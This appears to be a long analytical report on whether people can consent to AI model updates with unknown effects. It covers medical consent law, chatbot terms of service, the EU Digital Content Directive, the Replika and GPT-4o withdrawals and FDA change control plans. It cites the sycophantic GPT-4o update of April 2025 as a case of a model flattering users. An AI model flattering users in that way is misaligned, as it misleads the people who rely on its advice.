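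### The argument for consenting to a process

The research rules suggest that people could consent to the way a developer makes and supervises updates, instead of to a list of effects. The argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Consent protects a person's control over what happens to them. It requires an understanding of what matters to the decision, but not a prediction of every outcome.
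2. When nobody can list an update's effects, what matters most is what the developer may change, how it will look for harm, what it will do if it finds any, and how the person can leave.
3. The developer can state these facts in advance, and the person can understand them.
4. Limits restrict what the person can lose, monitoring supplies information as it emerges, and the right to leave lets the person act on that information. The person therefore keeps control after agreeing.
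5. So someone who voluntarily agrees to such a process can validly accept unlisted effects that fall within its limits.

Medical law offers some support for the idea that people can consent to a range of possibilities. Cohen discusses *Perna v. Pirozzi* (1983), in which a New Jersey patient expected one urologist to operate but two of his colleagues did so instead. The court held that a patient who chooses a particular surgeon is entitled to that surgeon. But it added that doctors in a group may explain that any of them might operate, and the patient may accept this. The comparison is imperfect because a patient can ask about the colleagues' records, while nobody can examine the record of a model version that the developer has not yet built.

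People may not be able to understand the process. Cohen cites research in which most patients did not understand the information they received, even when it was carefully designed. Arrangements for monitoring and leaving may be easier to explain than technical risks, but a developer should check by asking people afterward what they think they accepted.

#### Is it a blank check?

Someone who agrees to a process for updating a model can easily end up permitting any change. The statement "We may improve the model," for example, sets no limit on updates. A promise that a new version will agree with the old one on 98% of stored cases limits only the behavior that the developer measures, and the unknown effects may appear in other behavior. Limits on what the system can do are more reliable. If the software cannot change a dose without a doctor's approval, that limit holds however the update changes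 the model, although it protects the patient only if the doctor really checks.

A signed agreement can also help a defendant in court, who may avoid liability under the doctrine of assumption of risk by showing that the injured person knowingly and voluntarily accepted the danger. Stein, in *Assuming the Risks of Artificial Intelligence*, warns that a broad reading of the doctrine could deny compensation to most injured AI users, because they chose to use the technology. Few users understand the risks well enough to accept them knowingly, so a narrow reading would almost never protect a defendant.

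A person can let a developer expose them to a risk without agreeing to bear the cost of any injury. The research rules already separate consent to the risk from responsibility for the cost when someone is negligent. Whitlock's case shows that a volunteer may still bear the whole loss when nobody is negligent. A developer that asks people to accept unknown effects therefore has good reason to offer compensation regardless of fault.

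#### Can people who depend on the system leave?

The right to leave may have little value in practice. Cohen imagines a future in which every doctor within reach uses AI, so a patient who refused it might receive no care. Cohen does not find this troubling if AI improves outcomes for all patients, since patients have no right to outdated methods. Updates rarely meet that condition. In the blood sugar study by Bilionis and colleagues, even updates that raised average accuracy changed the predictions for some children.

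Some updates may also make people less willing to leave, as the sycophantic version of GPT-4o seems to have done. A person whose chatbot has started to flatter them may see no reason to complain, so monitoring cannot depend on complaints. Leaving cannot undo a decision already made on bad advice.

A large hospital may be able to negotiate continued access to an old version of a model. A patient with an implanted device, or someone who relies on a chatbot for daily support, usually has much less bargaining power. If people would lose care they need by leaving, their agreement does little to justify the risk, and they need protection that does not depend on their consent. Consumers who accept a service's changing terms face a similar problem, which consumer law addresses separately.

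#### What about everyone else?

One person's consent to a model update does not cover the other people it affects. If an updated chatbot encourages a user to stop taking medication, the user's family may suffer too. If a hospital's updated model moves one patient up a waiting list, another patient moves down.

Tort law sometimes treats outsiders differently from participants. Whitlock had argued that the dive was an ultrahazardous activity, for which North Carolina imposes liability without fault. The US District Court for the Middle District of North Carolina rejected this argument because such liability protected other people, and Whitlock had taken part in the dive. A developer likewise needs a separate justification for imposing risks on people who never agreed to them. Independent review and liability for harm can provide part of that justification.

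The argument is therefore strongest for a competent adult who has a real alternative, uses a system with enforceable limits, and puts few other people at risk. The GPT-4o update of April 2025 met almost none of these conditions.

### Must doctors tell patients about medical AI?

Patients cannot agree to a process for updating an AI system if they do not know that their doctor uses one. Stein cites a news report that a Minnesota health system regularly used AI to help plan when patients should leave the hospital, without their knowledge.

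Cohen concluded in 2020 that US doctors would generally not be liable for failing to tell patients that AI had helped form a recommendation. Doctors draw on lectures, journal articles and memories of earlier patients, and the law does not require them to list these. A court could treat AI advice as another such influence. Some states also require informed consent only for surgery and other invasive procedures, which would exclude much diagnostic software.

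The system's opacity somewhat strengthens the case for disclosure, but Cohen doubts that it is decisive. A patient would surely want to know if a doctor had chosen a treatment by consulting a Magic 8-Ball, a fortune-telling toy. Yet doctors prescribe aspirin without telling patients that they do not know how it works. The difference is that doctors have good evidence that aspirin works. By this reasoning, a doctor may rely on an AI system that nobody can fully explain, as long as a clinical trial or a regulator's review gives good grounds to trust its results.

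Cohen finds a duty to disclose AI use more plausible in some situations. A doctor who falsely denies using AI when a patient asks might be liable. A claim is also stronger if the AI largely makes the decision, or if a hospital uses it to cut costs rather than improve care. As a matter of policy, Cohen would favor disclosure when a hospital or insurer restricts the doctor's freedom to reject the AI's recommendation, or when the doctor lacks good grounds to trust it.

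An update can remove those grounds. A trial provides evidence about the version tested, which the maker may since have changed. The doctor then needs a reason to think the old results still apply, such as a comparison of the two versions on relevant patients. Without one, Cohen's reasoning supports telling the patient, even if the original system needed no special mention.

In *Are clinicians ethically obligated to disclose their use of medical machine learning*, Hatherley (2024) argues against a moral duty to disclose, which the paper describes as the accepted view in the ethics literature. One argument for the duty is that patients have a right to refuse AI because of rational concerns about its future effects on society. Hatherley replies that such a right would be implausibly broad, since it would also let patients refuse many other healthcare practices that raise such concerns. Another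 argument relies on safety risks such as bias. Hatherley replies that doctors do not have to disclose their own biases, and that hospitals should not use unsafe systems in the first place.

Hatherley also warns that disclosure could harm patients by helping hospitals and developers avoid responsibility. A hospital that uses an unreliable system could point out that the patient knew and agreed. This is a serious objection to replacing safety checks with a consent form, but a hospital can use both, and the law can prevent the form from excusing negligence.

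Hatherley's conclusion covers only systems that support doctors' decisions and whose parameters stay fixed after release. It does not directly settle what to do when a maker replaces one fixed version with another. A patient in long-term care may encounter several such versions.

Evidence about what patients want could help courts apply the patient-based test. Cohen describes a 2017 survey of more than 11,000 people in several countries, which YouGov ran for the consulting firm PwC. Respondents said whether they would let a robot operate instead of a doctor if studies showed that the robot did it better. The share who would agree ranged from 36% in the UK to 73% in Nigeria for minor surgery, and from 27% to 69% in the same two countries for major surgery.

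Such answers do not show whether patients would want to hear about AI that only advises their doctor, let alone about an update to it. Cohen suggests giving people realistic medical scenarios, with and without information about AI, to see whether the information changes their decisions. A study of updates could vary how much the system's advice had changed and whether the old version was still available. Even clear results would not settle the legal question, because courts ask what a reasonable patient would find significant, which is partly a judgment about what patients ought to care about.

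### When an update arrives during treatment

An update during treatment can make a patient's earlier consent out of date. Hatherley and Sparrow (2022), in *Diachronic and synchronic variation in the performance of adaptive machine learning systems*, consider medical systems that keep learning after release. Such a system may change between a patient's visits, and copies at different hospitals may carry different risks. They conclude that standard product information may not be enough for informed consent, and that the maker may be unable to state the risks of a particular version.

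They are concerned with AI that helps deliver treatment, such as robotic surgery. They see little effect on consent when AI only supports a doctor's decisions, because doctors do not usually have to disclose the technology behind their recommendations. That distinction is sensible if the doctor reaches an independent judgment, but less convincing if the doctor almost always follows the software.

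A direct comparison may remove part of the uncertainty for an individual patient. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an AI system plans a patient's 30 sessions of radiotherapy, and the maker updates it after session 12. The hospital runs both versions on 500 stored cases and finds important differences in 15, or 3%. The patient can learn little about her own treatment from that figure, but the hospital can also run both versions on her scans. Her doctor can then tell her whether the plans match. If they differ, the doctor can explain how, and she can decide whether to continue with the old plan. The comparison would not show how the new version will respond to scans she has not yet had.

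The research rules require notice of significant new findings, and participants can then use their right to leave. They do not demand a new signature after every change. Applied to updates during treatment, the same approach would make fresh consent necessary in the following cases:

- The update changes this patient's treatment in a way that a reasonable patient would consider significant.
- The AI takes on a larger role, for example by adjusting treatment that it previously only recommended.
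- The update goes beyond the limits that the patient originally accepted, or the evidence for the old version no longer applies to the new one.
- New findings reveal a risk that might make the patient unwilling to continue.

For smaller changes, a notice would usually be enough. Asking for consent every time could teach patients to agree without reading.

Sometimes the old version is more dangerous because it has a serious fault that the update corrects. The hospital should then explain why it is making the change, but it should not offer to keep using software it knows is unsafe. The patient can still choose between the updated system, treatment without it and no treatment, if those options are medically available.

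## What do consumers agree to when a service changes itself?

People who use a chatbot accept terms of service that usually let the company change the service whenever it likes and promise very little about how the model will behave. EU law sets conditions for such changes, but the most demanding one works only if the company knows beforehand that a change will harm people's use of the service.

### What chatbot terms promise

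In *Terms of (Ab)Use*, Pandit, Blankvoort and colleagues (2026) examined the consumer terms of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Copilot, DeepSeek and Le Chat as of November 2025. All six companies promised 30 days' notice of changes to the terms, but reserved the right to change the service itself without notice. A company could therefore replace the model without changing the contract. None clearly described the features it was supplying or gave any assurance about accuracy, performance or stability.

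OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026), which apply outside Europe, follow this pattern. OpenAI supplies its services "as is," so the user accepts them with whatever faults they have. It also limits its liability to the greater of $100 or the amount the user paid in the previous 12 months. If bad advice after an update costs someone $5,000, a free user could recover at most $100, and a subscriber paying $20 a month could recover at most $240. Users may have further rights in places that do not allow such limits. Most disputes go to individual arbitration unless the user opts out within 30 days of opening the account.

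The Future of Life Institute's *Can we rely on information sharing?* (2023) already reported "as is" clauses in the terms of all five developers it examined.

OpenAI's *Europe Terms of Use* give users more protection. OpenAI promises to use reasonable skill and care and to give 30 days' notice of changes that "materially adversely impact" the user. But it can only give notice of harm it expects. If it has acted with professional diligence, it accepts responsibility only for losses that result from a breach of the terms or that were reasonably foreseeable when the user agreed to them. A user who agreed in 2023 would struggle to show that a strange effect of a 2026 update was foreseeable then. The contract therefore leaves much of the risk of unknown effects with the user, although it cannot remove rights that consumer law guarantees.

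### Why clicking "accept" is weak evidence of agreement

Pandit and colleagues cite several studies showing that people do not read terms of service, which are long and hard to understand. One of those studies called uninformed acceptance "the biggest lie on the Internet."

Reading the terms carefully would hardly make consumers better informed, because the terms do not describe the current model's behavior and so give them nothing to compare a later version with. Consumers also accept the terms once, while the model may change many times. OpenAI treats use of the service as agreement and tells anyone who objects to a change to stop using it. People can arguably consent to an open-ended process if it has limits, monitoring and a realistic way to leave. Chatbot terms offer a way to leave but hardly restrict what the company may change.

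Under an EU directive on unfair contract terms, a term may be unfair if it lets a supplier alter a product's characteristics "without a valid reason." Pandit and colleagues argue that the chatbot terms may be unfair for this reason. In their view, a company that gives improvement as its reason should have to show that consumers are meant to benefit, or do benefit, and that it has told them about the change. Their argument is about how courts should read the law, and no ruling on chatbot updates yet supports it.

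### The EU's conditions for changing a digital service

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2019/770* (2019), known as the Digital Content Directive, covers paid digital services and many free ones for which consumers provide personal data. Article 19 applies when a company changes a continuing service more than is needed to keep it in conformity, which means matching the contract and what consumers can reasonably expect. A company can therefore repair a fault without meeting the conditions below, but it must meet them to improve a working service.

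Suppose a company releases an update to make its chatbot's tone more natural, without knowing whether the update also affects the advice the chatbot gives.

- **Valid reason.** The contract must allow the change and give a valid reason for it. OpenAI's European terms mention legal and safety reasons, but also changes made "in the usual course of developing our Services." A court might find that too broad. A company could state a narrower reason without knowing the update's effects.
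- **No extra cost.** The consumer must not have to pay more because of the change. Most updates meet this condition.
- **Clear information.** The company must tell the consumer about the change in a clear and comprehensible way. It can do this if a description of what it changed is enough. It cannot fully do it if it must also describe how the chatbot's answers will differ.
- **Advance notice and a right to leave.** If the change harms the consumer's access or use more than slightly, the consumer may end the contract free of charge. The company must explain this reasonably in advance on a durable medium, such as an email, and describe the change and when it will happen.

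Because the update's effects are unknown, advance notice is the first condition to fail. The company owes this notice only if the update causes more than minor harm, and it cannot tell on release day whether the update will. If courts required clear information to include changes in behavior, the company would already have failed to provide it.

OpenAI did not announce its sycophantic update of April 2025 in advance, and the update would probably have been hard to reconcile with the information condition under any interpretation.

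A cautious company could send the full notice before every update. This might satisfy the directive, but users would soon ignore the notices.

The right to leave can also expire before anyone discovers a harmful effect. The consumer has 30 days to leave, counted from the change or from receiving the information, whichever is later. If a company sends a general notice on February 20 and updates the chatbot on March 1, the right would expire on March 31, even if nobody discovered the harm until May. A consumer could argue that the 30 days should start only when the company explains the harmful effect, but Article 19 does not settle the point.

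Article 19 also contains an exception that works better when an update's effects are unknown. The consumer loses the right to leave if the company lets them keep the unmodified version at no additional cost and that version remains in conformity. This doesn't require anyone to predict the harm, because a consumer who notices a problem can stay with the old version. When OpenAI restored GPT-4o in August 2025, only paying customers got it back. A free user would have had to subscribe, so the exception probably would not have applied to them.

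### Unfair and deceptive changes in the United States

The United States has no general equivalent of Article 19 and relies mainly on federal and state laws against unfair or deceptive business practices. Under federal law, a practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their decisions. A practice is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and its benefits do not outweigh that injury.

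Apple faced such claims over an effect it knew about. It had used software updates to slow some older iPhones so that worn batteries would not make them shut down unexpectedly. This came to light in December 2017, and owners had filed 66 class actions by June 2018, according to Law Street Media's *MDL Court Grants Final Approval to iPhone Throttling Suit Settlement*. *In Re*, a case summary by the law firm Cohen Milstein, records that the owners alleged unfair and deceptive practices.

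Apple agreed to pay between $310 million and $500 million in a settlement over iPhone performance. Blackburn (2023), in *Judge OKs $500M Deal Over IPhone Performance*, reported that a judge gave renewed final approval in February 2023, more than five years after the news broke. Each eligible owner was due about $65, according to AARP's *Three Years After Settlement, Owners of Old iPhones to get $65*.

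Fortune (2020) reported that Apple also settled with a group of states without admitting wrongdoing. According to the California Attorney General, the resulting court order requires Apple to clearly notify affected customers when an iOS update materially affects a phone's processing performance. Apple can comply because it can measure processing speed before it releases an update, but an AI developer has no single measurement for detecting that a chatbot has started to give worse advice.

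Some changes to a chatbot are as easy to measure as a phone's speed. In January 2026, OpenAI reduced GPT-5.2's reasoning time at two settings. It also mistakenly reduced the time at the "Extended" setting, which is meant for questions that need more thought. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* state that the company restored that setting on February 4, 25 days later. A duty like Apple's could work well for this kind of change.

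Deception law is less useful when the company does not know about an effect, because the company cannot be hiding it. The company can still mislead users by claiming an update is safer than its tests justify. The unfairness test does not depend on what the company knew, so it could in principle cover an unknown effect, but someone would have to prove a substantial injury.

### Replika's change to its AI companions

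Replika is an app that gives each user an AI companion, and some paying users engaged in erotic role-play with theirs. On February 3, 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered the company to stop processing Italians' data, citing reports that minors could reach sexual content. The company had 20 days to comply or risk a fine of up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide turnover. It removed erotic role-play for users everywhere without alerting them, and companions that had joined in now replied "let's change the subject."

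De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI*, compared 3,072 posts in Replika communities on Reddit from before the change with 9,721 posts from the weeks after it. Negative posts rose from about 23 a day to 141. Posts that mentioned mental health problems rose from 4 to 63, or from 0.13% to 0.65% of all posts, and posts that mentioned refunds rose from 3 to 321. In a sample of 100 posts that software had classified as sad, 60 linked the sadness to changes in the companion.

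These figures come from people who chose to post, so we can't use them to estimate how many users suffered. The researchers also ran an experiment with 320 users of companion apps. Those who imagined an update that made their companion cold toward them expected to mourn more than those who imagined no change. Imagined grief is weaker evidence than real grief, but random assignment makes it more likely that the imagined change caused the difference.

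Replika's owner knew it was removing erotic role-play and could have told its subscribers. Free users never had access to that feature, yet some of them also reported that their companions' personalities had changed. If they were right, a notice about the removed feature alone would have described only part of the update's effect.

On March 24 the company let people who had joined before February 1 return to their original companions. The company therefore still had the old version and could have offered users this choice from the beginning, at least outside Italy.

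### The two withdrawals of GPT-4o

OpenAI first removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on August 7, 2025, when it launched GPT-5. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analyzed 1,482 English-language posts on X from the protest that followed. About 27% expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion, and about 13% described relying on it for work or other practical tasks. One user, who had treated the model as a partner in a creative business, called its removal without notice "a huge blow."

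Of the posts that mentioned a loss of choice, 28% also appealed to users' rights, compared with 15% of other posts. The posts came from only 381 accounts, and Lai does not claim that the loss of choice caused the appeals to rights.

*Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) treats the protest as grief over a lost attachment, "not a rational assessment of capability loss." The work-related complaints in Lai's sample do not fit this description well. Attachment can also be a good reason to want a say in a change, because consent protects choices that others consider unwise.

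OpenAI's Sam Altman promised "plenty of notice" before any future retirement of GPT-4o, according to TechBriefly's *OpenAI to retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT next month* (2026). On January 29, 2026, OpenAI (2026) gave 15 days' notice that it would retire the model from ChatGPT on February 13. It explained that it had improved the newer models' personality and creative abilities, and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day.

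That percentage is less informative than it seems because only paying customers could still select GPT-4o, so most users could not have chosen it. Even 0.1% of the 500 million people who used ChatGPT each week in April 2025 would be 500,000 people. Business customers could use GPT-4o in customized versions of ChatGPT until April 3, longer than other customers, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*.

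For *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, Wu (2026) collected 61,846 posts from 6,270 accounts that used the protest's hashtag between August 2025 and March 2026. Among the posts that made a specific demand, 46% wanted OpenAI to explain its decisions or take responsibility for them, and 42% wanted to keep or regain access to GPT-4o. About 12% asked for a fairer transition, such as longer notice or an adequate replacement, and only 1% asked for compensation or a similar remedy. The exact percentages are uncertain because an AI model sorted the posts and Wu has not yet checked how reliably it classified the demands. People who use a protest hashtag also do not represent all ChatGPT users.

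### Do notice and version pinning give people a choice?

OpenAI's notice periods have varied considerably.

| Model | Announced | Removed from ChatGPT | Notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (first removal) | August 7, 2025 | August 7, 2025 | None |
| GPT-4o (retirement) | January 29, 2026 | February 13, 2026 | 15 days |
| GPT-4.5 | May 28, 2026 | June 27, 2026 | 30 days |
| o3 | May 28, 2026 | August 26, 2026 | 90 days |

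Notice is most useful while the old and new versions are both available, because users can then try them on the same tasks. Someone who uses a model for monthly accounts could compare the versions once in a 30-day overlap and about three times in a 90-day one. These trials mainly reveal differences that occur often.

A notice period also doesn't help people who miss the announcement. When OpenAI retired GPT-5.1 in March 2026, existing conversations automatically continued on a newer model.

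Retirement notices do not cover updates that a company makes to a model while keeping its name. On February 10, 2026, OpenAI announced that it was updating GPT-5.2 Instant to make its responses "more measured and grounded in tone." It offered no way to keep the earlier behavior and no waiting period, though users would have had weeks to prepare for a retirement.

Version pinning lets customers stay on a fixed, dated version of a model. They can test a new version on their own cases and move when they are satisfied, so they do not have to rely on the developer's predictions of how it will behave. Pinning is mainly available to businesses and programmers, who use the model through an API, which lets their software send it requests. Ordinary ChatGPT users can at most choose from the older models that OpenAI still lists.

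Customers can pin only the versions that the developer chooses to preserve. OpenAI's API offered the 2025 ChatGPT version of GPT-4o under a name that always pointed to the latest version. OpenAI removed that option on February 17, 2026. According to Wu, the most recent dated version of GPT-4o was still the one from November 2024, so customers who wanted the later model could not pin it.

The system around a model can also change while the model itself stays the same. In September 2025 Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, confirmed that the system could switch to another model in the middle of a sensitive or emotional conversation, whichever model the user had selected. This may have protected some users, but it meant that choosing GPT-4o did not guarantee an answer from it.

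### The cost and safety of old versions

Companies have a reasonable objection to keeping every old version. As eWeek's *OpenAI to Retire GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, and o4-Mini in ChatGPT* points out, each additional model needs support, evaluation and safety monitoring, and takes up computing capacity that could serve other users. A company that updates its model every month would have 12 versions to maintain after a year.

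This is a good argument for limiting how many versions a company keeps and for how long, but a weaker one for replacing a model overnight. A company that made major changes every two months could keep each old version for 90 days and have only one or two extra versions to run at a time. It could also save money by offering old versions only to people who ask for them.

Old versions may also be less safe. GPT-4o had a history of sycophancy, and OpenAI has said GPT-5 reduced unhealthy emotional reliance compared with it. People who depend on a model may be especially keen to keep it, so their wish to keep it does not show that it is good for them. But OpenAI did not give safety as a reason in its January 2026 announcement, and it continued to offer GPT-4o through the API. If a company believes a model is too dangerous for consumers, it should present evidence about that model and explain why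 other customers may still use it.

When a company has such evidence, it should withdraw the dangerous version quickly and explain why. Article 19 can allow this, because its conditions do not apply to changes needed to keep a service in conformity. Apple also had a protective reason for its update, since slowing the phones made them less likely to shut down without warning. But it could have told owners about the slowdown when it released the update, and many could then have decided whether to replace the battery.

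## How does medical device law approve changes before they are made?

OpenAI can change ChatGPT without asking a regulator, but a company that sells AI as a medical device in the United States often needs permission from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before it releases an update. The company can get that permission early by including a plan for later changes when it submits the device for review. If the FDA authorizes this predetermined change control plan (PCCP), updates that follow the plan need no new application.

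PCCPs appeared as early as 2020, according to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). Congress gave them an explicit legal basis in December 2022, when it added section 515C to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act.

A PCCP resembles a process that a patient might consent to when nobody can list an update's effects. It limits what the company may change and commits the company to particular tests. But the FDA approves the plan, and patients usually have no say. FDA reviewers can demand evidence that few patients could evaluate, so their approval is better informed than a patient's consent would be. They still have to decide before the new version exists, so they can't examine its behavior.

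### When a change needs a new application

Most AI devices reach the US market through a 510(k) notification, in which the maker shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already legally on sale. High-risk devices need premarket approval. A new kind of device with low or moderate risk can go through De Novo classification. The FDA has authorized about 1,450 AI-enabled devices since 1995, mostly for radiology, cardiology and neurology, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*.

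FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) summarizes the rules for changing a device, which depend on how FDA authorized the device. The maker of a 510(k) device must apply again before a change that "could significantly affect the safety or effectiveness of the device," or before a major change in its intended use. The threshold is lower for a device with premarket approval, for which any change that affects safety or effectiveness requires a further application, with some exceptions.

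The maker is the first to judge whether a change crosses the threshold. If it decides the change does not, it documents the change in its own records and can release the update. Makers of devices with premarket approval also list such changes in periodic reports to the FDA.

The word "could" helps when an update's effects are unknown, because the maker must apply even without proof that the update will harm anyone. But a maker that has hardly looked for side effects may see little reason to think there could be any.

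The FDA has refused to replace this system with general trust in experienced companies. In April 2026 it rejected a petition from Harrison.ai to exempt some radiology AI from FDA review. Carey's *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments* quotes the agency's reply that one clearance may not show that a manufacturer is proficient in the processes used to develop that device, let alone in those suited to all future devices of the same types. The FDA suggested that manufacturers could achieve some of the petition's aims with PCCPs, through which it approves a specified process for a specified device.

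### Software outside device law

These rules apply only to software that legally counts as a medical device. Section 520(o) of the same Act excludes several kinds of software, including some that helps health professionals make decisions. The FDA updated its guidance on this decision-support software in January 2026. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) explains that the agency considers whether the software supports a professional's judgment instead of replacing or directing it, and whether the professional can independently review the basis for a recommendation. A program that suggests a drug and shows the guideline behind it therefore has a better claim to the exclusion than one that gives an unexplained instruction.

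An update could change whether a product needs the FDA's permission. Suppose a hospital uses an assistant that lists treatment options with their sources. Its maker switches to a newer language model, and the assistant starts telling doctors which option to choose and citing fewer sources. The product may now need permission, even though the maker did not set out to change its purpose. The maker will know this only if it checks how directive the answers have become.

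The law is less settled for general chatbots. The FDA acknowledges that people use generative AI in healthcare for purposes that may fall outside its device oversight. Covington notes that the agency has not explained which features would make such a product a device. A person who asks ChatGPT about stopping a medication may therefore have none of the protections described below.

### The three parts of a plan

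The FDA issued its final guidance on PCCPs for AI in December 2024 and reissued it in August 2025. The reissued version recommends the same three parts and applies to the same three routes to market. The explanations below follow the December 2024 text, which is fuller.

- **Description of modifications.** The maker lists each change it plans to make, with specifications for how the changed device should perform. "Improve the model" would be too vague. The plan covers only changes that would otherwise need a new application, since the maker can already make smaller ones without asking.
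- **Modification protocol.** The maker describes how it will develop, test and release each change. The protocol covers the handling of data, retraining, performance tests and update procedures. It also contains acceptance criteria, which are the results that a new version must achieve before release.
- **Impact assessment.** The maker weighs the benefits and risks of each change, and of all the changes together, and explains how the protocol reduces the risks.

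The guidance is not binding, and a maker can propose another approach that satisfies the law. Under the guidance, makers must test the model on data that were never used to train it. These data should represent the device's intended patients and should generally come from different hospitals or clinics than the training data.

A maker that sets its acceptance criteria in advance cannot lower them after seeing a disappointing result. OpenAI could have used such criteria in April 2025, for example one that blocked any release until someone had explained the expert testers' concerns.

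The impact assessment also covers interactions between changes, which were another cause of that episode. Reviewers can assess a plan with two narrow changes much more easily than one with ten.

The FDA authorizes a plan for the version of the device it reviewed with that plan. If the manufacturer makes a significant change outside the plan, it must apply again and have the plan re-established for the changed device. Under section 515C, a company that wants to show that its new device is equivalent to one with a PCCP must compare it with the version the FDA originally authorized, without any changes made under the plan, so that unreviewed updates don't become the standard for other products.

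PCCPs are optional, and most makers of AI-enabled devices do not use them. RAPS's *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* reports this from a research letter by Patryk Dabek and colleagues, who examined 2023 to 2025 and called the low use a "missed opportunity." The guidance allows plans in which software updates the model automatically as it learns from new data. But according to Helsedirektoratet, Norway's health directorate, the FDA had not approved any continuous-learning device as of November 2024.

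### What users learn about an update

Under section 515C, the FDA may require a plan to include labeling that users need as the device changes. It may also require the maker to notify people if the device does not function as intended under the plan. Because the FDA has discretion over these requirements, the notice users get depends partly on what it asks for in each case. In the webinar *Final Guidance* (2025), FDA staff advised makers to describe the plan in the labeling where appropriate.

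Labeling mainly reaches the hospital or doctor who uses the device. These provisions do not give patients a right to hear about each update or refuse it. A duty to report that a device is not working as intended depends on someone noticing the problem, so it offers little protection against an effect nobody is looking for.

### When an update misses its criteria

FDA staff explained the procedure in the same webinar. Before releasing an update, the maker checks whether the plan describes the change and whether the maker followed the plan's methods and met its performance criteria. If both are true, the maker documents its analysis and releases the update without another FDA review.

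If not, the plan no longer covers the update, and the ordinary rules require the maker to work out whether the change could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. The maker will usually need to submit a new application, because a PCCP contains only changes important enough to need one. It can also keep the old version in use while it tries again.

If a maker keeps testing new versions, one may meet the criteria by luck. Suppose a new version must detect at least 90% of 1,000 test cases. A version whose true detection rate is 89% has about a 17% chance of passing. If the maker tested five such versions and the results were independent, there would be about a 60% chance that at least one passed. Results on the same test cases would not be fully independent, but a sound protocol should still limit how often the maker can reuse those cases.

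### An update that follows the plan

The FDA's guidance includes patient monitoring software among its examples. The following case uses the same kind of product, with invented details and numbers.

A company sells software that analyzes heart rate, blood pressure and oxygen readings from adults in intensive care. It sounds an alarm when it predicts that a patient is about to deteriorate. The software works, but nurses complain about false alarms. In its PCCP, the company proposes to reduce these by retraining the model on new records. The inputs, type of model and intended use will stay the same.

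Under the protocol, the company will test each retrained model on records from hospitals that supplied no training data. These records contain 1,000 episodes of deterioration. An alarm counts as correct if it sounds in the two hours before an episode. The main risk in the impact assessment is that a model with fewer false alarms might also miss more real emergencies. The company therefore sets a minimum detection rate and checks it separately by sex and age group.

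| Measure | Current version | Acceptance criterion | New version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Episodes with an alarm beforehand | 90% | At least 90% | 92% |
| False alarms per 100 patient-days | 40 | No more than 30 | 28 |
| Largest fall in detection for any sex or age group | Not applicable | No more than 2 percentage points | 1 percentage point |

The new version meets every criterion. With 1,000 episodes, the 95% confidence interval for its detection rate is about 90% to 94%, so it is unlikely to be much worse than the current version. The company confirms that it followed the protocol, records its analysis, revises the labeling and tells its hospital customers what has changed. It then releases the update, and the FDA does not review the new version.

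If the company discovered that the model could also predict deterioration a day ahead and wanted to sell it for that purpose, the plan would not cover that use. The company would have to assess the change under the ordinary rules, which require a new application for a major change in intended use.

### An update that follows the plan and still does harm

Now suppose that the new version gets the same scores but sounds its alarms later, because it has learned to avoid many false alarms by waiting for clearer signs of trouble. The protocol counts an alarm five minutes before an emergency the same as one an hour before, so the delay doesn't lower the model's score.

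The update raised the detection rate from 90% to 92%, but the software now gives at least 20 minutes' warning in only 460 of the 1,000 episodes, down from 720. If a medical team needs 20 minutes to prepare, the update has made the software much less useful.

The company's tests would have detected a fall in overall detection, an increase in false alarms or a large loss of accuracy for one of the listed groups. They would have been less reliable for a small group, because with 100 episodes a fall of two percentage points means only two patients. They would have missed the delay, because warning time was not one of the criteria. A company that simply followed the plan could lawfully release the update and believe it was an improvement.

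The company could have discovered this effect, since it already had the records it needed to measure warning time. An FDA reviewer who read the plan might have asked about warning time before any model existed, and an intensive care nurse almost certainly would have. The choice of criteria is therefore the most important part of the review, and it would benefit from the advice of people who use the device.

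If the company noticed the delay before release, it would struggle to defend releasing the update under the plan. The FDA authorized retraining to reduce false alarms, on the understanding that the device would remain safe and effective. The change described in the plan arguably doesn't include a large loss of warning time. But the two questions in the FDA's procedure do not require a maker to look for effects that its protocol leaves out, so a maker that looks less carefully can release an update more easily.

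A better protocol could partly correct this. The company could compare the two versions on every stored record and explain any common difference before release, whether or not a criterion covered it. This is practical for alarm software, which has few possible outputs, but a language model can change in many more ways.

### Can a plan cover a generative model?

On August 18, 2026, the FDA published the discussion paper *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, which contains 26 questions for the public. It is neither draft nor final guidance, and it leaves open whether the FDA would need new legal powers. It is still the best available evidence of the agency's thinking on the problem.

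According to the paper, regulators have traditionally relied on testing a representative sample of a device's inputs and outputs, but the range for generative devices "may be too large for such testing to be practical" (quoted in RAPS's *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating genAI devices*). A predetermined change control plan (PCCP) has the same difficulty because its acceptance criteria consist of such tests.

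The FDA has little experience with generative AI devices. The Congressional Research Service found no sign that the agency had authorized any, and MedTech Dive reports that no device on the market uses generative AI in a regulated way. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) disagrees, citing a product from UpDoc that the FDA cleared in December 2025. Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies obtain clearance, describes the product as a conversational interface around a fixed protocol, so the disagreement may be about whether such a product counts as a generative AI device.

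This kind of design suits a PCCP better than a fully open-ended chatbot does. If fixed rules choose the treatment, an update to the language model cannot change those rules. The update can still cause harm, for instance if the model then records a patient's blood sugar as 80 instead of 180 and passes the wrong number to the rules. But the maker can list such errors and test for them, and a supervising clinician has a specific decision to check.

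#### Testing the device like a doctor

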